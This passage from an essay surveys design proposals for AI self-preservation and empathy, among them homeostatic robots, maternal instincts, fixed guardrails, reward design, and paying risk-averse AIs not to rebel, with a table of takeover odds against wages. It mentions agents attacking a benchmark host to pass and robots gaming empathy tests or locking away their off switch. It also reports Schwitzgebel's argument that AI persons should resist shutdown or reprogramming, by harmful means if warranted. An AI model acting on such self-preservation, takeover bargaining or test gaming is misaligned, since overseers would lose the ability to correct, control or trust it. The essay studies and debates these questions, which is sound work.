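The main difficulty is that a model with no drive to survive still has an instrumental reason to keep running. For current models this reason seems weak, since one clear sentence overrode it in Google DeepMind's tests. A designer could weaken it further by making the model uncertain about what people want, as in the off-switch game. But a ban on self-preservation as an end would do little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which mostly seemed to be trying to get a passing score. A written rule also helps only as far as training makes the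 model follow it. OpenAI's rules about scope cover the kind of thing those agents did, and the agents broke them anyway.

### Starting from a vulnerable machine

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed almost the opposite in 2019, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They argued that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its overarching goal, as living things do. They wanted to build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the whole body could register damage and strain. Such a robot would have something like feelings, and its actions would matter to it.

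In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied this idea to safety in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They objected that most work on artificial empathy covers only its cognitive side or only its outward display. A machine that reads people's feelings but has none of its own might behave like a sociopath. They concluded that a machine must itself be vulnerable to have full empathy.

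For the care robot, this could work roughly as follows:

1. The engineer gives the robot a soft skin and a homeostatic drive, so that damage and low charge count against it.
2. The robot learns which situations and expressions go with its own good and bad states.
3. It uses what it has learned to infer the old man's states.
4. The engineer makes his inferred distress count as the robot's own.

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents are a small version of this design. They also show that the fourth step doesn't follow from the others, because agents that could see a partner's hunger let the partner starve until the researchers coupled the two agents' drives.

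This proposal builds on the specification reading. If a self-regarding reward is easy to write and an other-regarding one is hard, the engineer starts with the easy one and derives the other from it. But the second stage may fail after the first succeeds, leaving a machine that has a drive to protect itself but no concern for anyone else.

Suppose a designer tries to instill self-protection first and then concern for others. If the first stage works 90% of the time and the second works in half of those cases, 45% of attempts produce an empathic robot and another 45% produce a purely self-protective one. If the second stage works in only 10% of those cases, 81% of attempts produce a purely self-protective robot. The plan is therefore most dangerous when concern for others is much harder to instill than self-protection.

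Designers could couple self-protection with concern for others from the first day of training, so that there is never a purely selfish stage. Homeostatic needs are also limited, which makes a robot that has them less worrying than a machine that always seeks more. A robot with a set point of 80% charge has no use for a second battery once it reaches that level. But a robot built to avoid damage can nearly always make itself a little safer, for instance by locking the door to the room with its off switch.

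The engineer could also keep the robot small and weak until it passes tests of empathy. This would limit the harm if the second stage failed, but a robot that protects itself and understands the tests has a reason to pass them even if it doesn't care about him.

Concern for others may not require a vulnerable body. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made a language model more compassionate toward animals, and then people, using only documents. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, that model has learned to give compassionate answers without having any concern for others. Nobody has a test that would settle this. It would be more useful to designers to know which kind of machine keeps helping when helping is to its own disadvantage, and an experimenter could test this by comparing machines that have vulnerable bodies with machines trained only on documents.

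### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI so that it cares about people. He expects any capable AI agent to quickly develop two goals, staying alive and gaining more control, and he doubts that people can stay in charge of machines much smarter than they are. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

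Hinton therefore accepts that self-protective drives arise easily, and he wants a drive to care for others that is strong enough to outweigh them. He has admitted that he doesn't know how to create one. Biology gives him some reason for hope, because mothers of many species risk their lives for their young. But that drive depends on close relatedness and the hormones of pregnancy, and a developer would have to find a substitute for both.

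A maternal machine might cause problems too. Mothers will harm strangers to protect a child, so an AI that felt this way about its owner could be a danger to other people. A mother also overrules her baby for its own good. If an old man wants to go out in the snow to see a friend, a robot that regards him as an infant may lock the door out of real concern for him.

### Hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what LeCun himself had been proposing for years. LeCun wants machines that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, subject to built-in guardrails. He said the two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, and that there would be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He thinks these guardrails would play the role in machines that instincts play in animals.

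He had described the design in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine predicts the outcome of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. Part of the cost comes from a fixed module that learning can't alter, much as an animal can't decide to enjoy pain. A second, trainable module learns to predict the fixed module's later output, so it acts as a value function.

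In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of the fixed module "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun with having a proposal at all, which he says most researchers in the area don't. The empathy guardrail runs into the symbol grounding problem, because an engineer can't write a fixed cost for the old man's loneliness before the machine has learned what loneliness is. If she uses a substitute, such as how often he smiles, fixing the module prevents the machine from rewriting the rule but not from gaming it. It may also prevent her from correcting the rule, unless she keeps a way to change it.

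LeCun thinks engineers can deal with such faults as they find them. He has compared AI safety to making jet engines reliable, which took decades of refinement rather than a single discovery. His reply is reasonable for machines that fail visibly. It is weaker for the robot that sedates the old man, because the engineer may not notice anything to fix.

### Copying parts of human kindness

Byrnes starts from the fact that humans are general intelligences and some of them care about strangers. He wants to find out how the human reward function produces compassion and then build a version of it for machines. Little current work addresses the reward function itself. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI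 mostly study how the brain learns from rewards and neglect what it finds rewarding.

A machine version would need three parts. The first is a set of concepts for human feelings, with labels that the reward function can read. The second is a way to make the machine apply these concepts when it sees or thinks about people. Ordinary face and speech detectors might be enough for this. The third is a reward that responds to those thoughts, as the proposed circuit in the human brain does.

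Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out parts of the human system that produce traits like spite and teenage angst. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone might lead a powerful machine to drug everyone into happiness. In humans, wanting to be the kind of person others admire restrains that impulse. It makes people take pride in keeping promises and respecting others' wishes, even when a lie or a little force would make everybody happier.

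How a machine comes to feel pride can affect what it learns. Byrnes compares two ways a man might become proud of knowing about wine. His friends may admire wine experts, or he may already love wine and come to admire others who love it too. If a machine learns honesty in the first way, by seeking a supervisor's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest, because the approval depends on how honest it seems. Byrnes therefore prefers the second way. A machine that hates being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same.

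Byrnes sees several ways for this to go wrong. The machine's sympathy might leave out some people, or extend to teddy bears. Its two drives might be badly balanced, so that the wish for happy humans gradually outweighs the other. And human decency may depend more than we like to think on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he notices that he pictures being found out and feels ashamed. A machine far cleverer than everyone around it would have no reason to picture that. He thinks pride can survive without any such risk, because he dislikes the idea of having lied even to people who wouldn't mind. But he expects this only in some minds, and doesn't know how to make sure that a machine has that kind of mind.

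This program treats the specification reading as a description of current knowledge and as a problem that research could solve. Nobody has confirmed the brain circuit the program relies on, and Byrnes himself doubts that his plan will work, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Byrnes's program also targets a kind of AI that learns from reward throughout its life, as he thinks brains do. One commenter on his article points out that developers already design rich reward functions for language models, by having a second model judge answers against a written constitution. Human writing supplies many of the labels that Byrnes's machine would lack. If systems of that kind remain dominant, the constitution may fill much of the role Byrnes gives to a reward circuit. But these systems would still reward only what the second model can detect, and Byrnes would expect a strong optimizer to find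 what it misses.

### Paying a machine not to rebel

The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley would use an AI's self-interest. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they consider an AI that has ended up with the wrong goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. It has little to lose by rebelling, because people will modify it or shut it down once they discover its goal. MacAskill and Thornley suggest giving it something to lose by paying it a wage that it can spend as it likes, subject to some checks.

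The wage would be enormous for an AI that values every extra dollar equally. If it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, it will turn down anything less than half the universe. MacAskill and Thornley therefore want developers to train AIs to be *risk-averse* about resources, which means that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. They recommend aiming for this formula, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

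utility = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

An AI that followed it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, since the first is worth 0.330 and the second 0.316. The formula never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. Their main example uses this limit:

1. Rebelling has a 50% chance of winning the universe, which is worth almost exactly 1, and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. That makes it worth 0.5.
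2. If the AI cooperates, people promise it a payment of x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. With a payment of $394, this comes to just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates.

Spread over time, $394 is a wage of about 10 cents a day. The same formula gives the smallest payment, in whole dollars, for other cases:

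| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance of receiving the payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 80% | 90% | $220 |
| 95% | 90% | No amount is enough |

A small payment will be enough to keep the AI from rebelling if it thinks people are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed, but otherwise no amount will be enough.

A wage should appeal to an AI whatever it turns out to want, even if it wants something for somebody else, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with resources. This is another case of instrumental convergence, and here it helps the employer. It is also why MacAskill and Thornley advise against paying in points that the company controls. An AI could learn to be cautious about points and still be willing to gamble for paper clips.

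They accept that it might be better if AIs didn't care about resources at all. But they expect training to produce a drive to acquire resources anyway, because so many tasks reward it, and they think this drive will be easier to shape than to remove. They combine this version of the emergence reading with the specification reading. It is hard to check whether an AI that wrote millions of lines of code really did what its instructions meant, but checking whether it chose the right gamble takes one line of arithmetic.

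### Training a taste for safe bets

One training method would offer an AI a choice such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, reward whichever answer the formula favors, and then actually pay out. The formula favors the gamble in this case because it implies little caution over such small sums. With $40 and $100, it favors the certain payment. A more ambitious method pays the AI during its ordinary training. If a run earns a score s between 0 and 1, for instance, the developer could pay −100 × ln(1 − s) dollars, which is $69 for a score of 0.5 and $230 for a score of 0.9. Under the formula, the utility of each payment equals the score, so training for the score also trains the desired attitude to money.

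Models also seem to learn risk aversion quickly. MacAskill and Thornley cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) finds that training can instill risk aversion in models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, including in situations unlike the training examples. The amount of training text mattered far more than anything else the researchers varied. They leave open whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for payment to secure a model's cooperation.

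Some models are already slightly risk-averse. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles at about 5% below their average payout at the lowest stakes and about 15% below it at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The researchers suggest that the frontier models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data.

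This is the right direction but a very long way from the target. A model that discounts by 15% would value an even chance of $20 million at about $8.5 million. An AI with MacAskill and Thornley's formula would value it at $69. They also describe a much milder version that would treat bets of around $1,000 almost neutrally, and even that one would value the same chance at only about $690,000. (Keeping it from rebelling in the main example would take $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which may still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.)

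Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to hope that caution about small sums carries over to much larger stakes. MacAskill and Thornley suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. In their early experiments, caution extended to astronomical stakes substantially but imperfectly. A reply on their behalf in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* says it is unclear whether superintelligent AIs can be made reliably risk-averse, but that the odds are good enough to justify trying.

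Too much caution is also a problem. If the 0.01 in the formula were 1, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394. Combining caution with unrestricted concern for others is also risky. MacAskill and Thornley imagine a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it carried a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to wipe out humanity to rule out fates worse than extinction. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, and would instead pair it with following instructions within limits. A company would have to be careful about adopting both this proposal and Hinton's.

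### When the wage stops working

Byrnes thinks the proposal assumes that people keep the AI under their control. He imagines an AI that runs 100 copies of itself on 100 servers around the world, each with its own bank account and income. If somebody offers this AI $500 to do as they ask, it has no more reason to care about the offer than about any other way to make $500.

This problem arises when an AI can already act freely in the world, as in the last row of the table. Such an AI can take what it wants at little risk, so its chance of success is close to 100%, and no one's promise is more reliable than that. Wealth alone doesn't cause the problem. With MacAskill and Thornley's formula, an AI with $1,000 safely in the bank needs the same $394 as one with nothing, because the savings scale down the value of both options equally.

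Companies could keep their AIs confined, but Byrnes points out that this would be expensive, because much of the money in advanced AI will come from systems that found companies and run them without supervision.

Confinement also creates a problem with advice. Suppose a company asks its confined AI how to stop a rival from releasing a dangerous one. If people act only on plans that they understand and like, the AI does best by offering a plan that sounds good. MacAskill and Thornley suggest several remedies, such as auditing some of the work in depth, having another AI criticize it, or paying years later when the results are known. Byrnes replies that paying later can't help here, because everyone may be dead if the plan fails. If people instead carry out whatever the AI proposes without understanding it, the AI is no longer confined. A defender of the proposal conceded to Byrnes that this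 was a real flaw, but said it would matter less if unconfined AIs turned out to be good at defense.

MacAskill and Thornley want to make deals with an AI early in its training, or with weaker AIs that come before it. They don't claim that deals would work on an AI that is nearly certain it would win if it rebelled. A company could pay the earlier or weaker AI to reveal that its goals are wrong, and then to help align its successors. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that this would remove useful warnings, because if weaker AIs took deals instead of rebelling, the first AI to rebel would be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI that confesses for money gives the same warning without the damage.

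That seems right if the confessions come. But the wage only provides more time, and someone still has to solve the problem that Byrnes and Hinton are working on. MacAskill and Thornley recommend paying every running copy, in case each one cares only about its own income. Hao and Ho's results suggest that how many copies to pay could depend on what a model has learned to call "I".

### What a machine might be owed

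All these proposals treat a machine's self-regard as something for people to remove, redirect or exploit. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that AI *persons* would have a right to it. These are systems with the moral standing of a human being, perhaps because they are conscious and can suffer and flourish as we do. He doesn't say that any exist, and doubts that anyone will know how to identify one within the next twenty years.

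Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She has humanlike intelligence and emotions, is happy, and wants nothing except the good of the girl she serves. If the engineer with the care robot succeeded completely, she might build something like Klara. Schwitzgebel thinks that would be an atrocity, because it would mean making a person who can't see that she matters as much as anyone else.

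Schwitzgebel argues that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned, in the sense that it never acts against human interests and shares human goals. A safe and aligned AI can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression, and he thinks any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both. He bases this second premise on the value of self-respect. We think it matters that people recognize the worth of others, and he says it would be odd if recognizing their own worth didn't matter too.

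The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building AI servants by comparing them to people who are content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel responds with the example of a man who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s. The man likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle on weekends. But he took the job because it suited him and would quit if the conditions became bad enough. A robot that chose its work in this way would be our equal, so it would be neither safe nor aligned.

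We admire a soldier who dies to save a child, but it would be a mistake for the soldier to die to spare a friend a 5% risk of death. Full alignment would require the second sacrifice too. Schwitzgebel even says that AI persons should be inclined to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, using harmful means if warranted.

Classical utilitarians can reject all this, as he acknowledges, because a world full of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure. Others may accept that Klara deserves self-respect but still think his conclusion asks too much. A person can know her own worth and be firmly unwilling to hurt anyone, and it isn't obvious that being readier to use violence would make her respect herself more.

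His objection applies most strongly to machines designed to disregard themselves. MacAskill and Thornley at least treat an AI as a party with its own interests, and they say that decency may require paying it far more than the minimum. But they would also shape its preferences so that it settles for very little, and a self-respecting worker who learned of this might resent it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* raises the same worry about whether people should be comfortable having created such agents.

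Designers can avoid the problem by building only machines that clearly lack the moral standing of a person. For doubtful cases, Schwitzgebel advises against making an AI safe and aligned unless you know that it isn't a person. This is awkward for Man and Damasio, whose robots are supposed to have something like feelings. Vulnerable machines might be the best candidates for real empathy, but it might also be wrong to design them to serve people.

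Schwitzgebel thinks it could be reasonable to set the principle aside in one case: if all of humanity were at risk and the only way to save it were to create one safe and aligned superintelligence with a person's standing. Some AI developers believe that the technology they are building could kill everyone, so they might say they are already in that situation. But they are making millions of copies, mostly to sell, and his exception covers only a single machine that is needed to save humanity.
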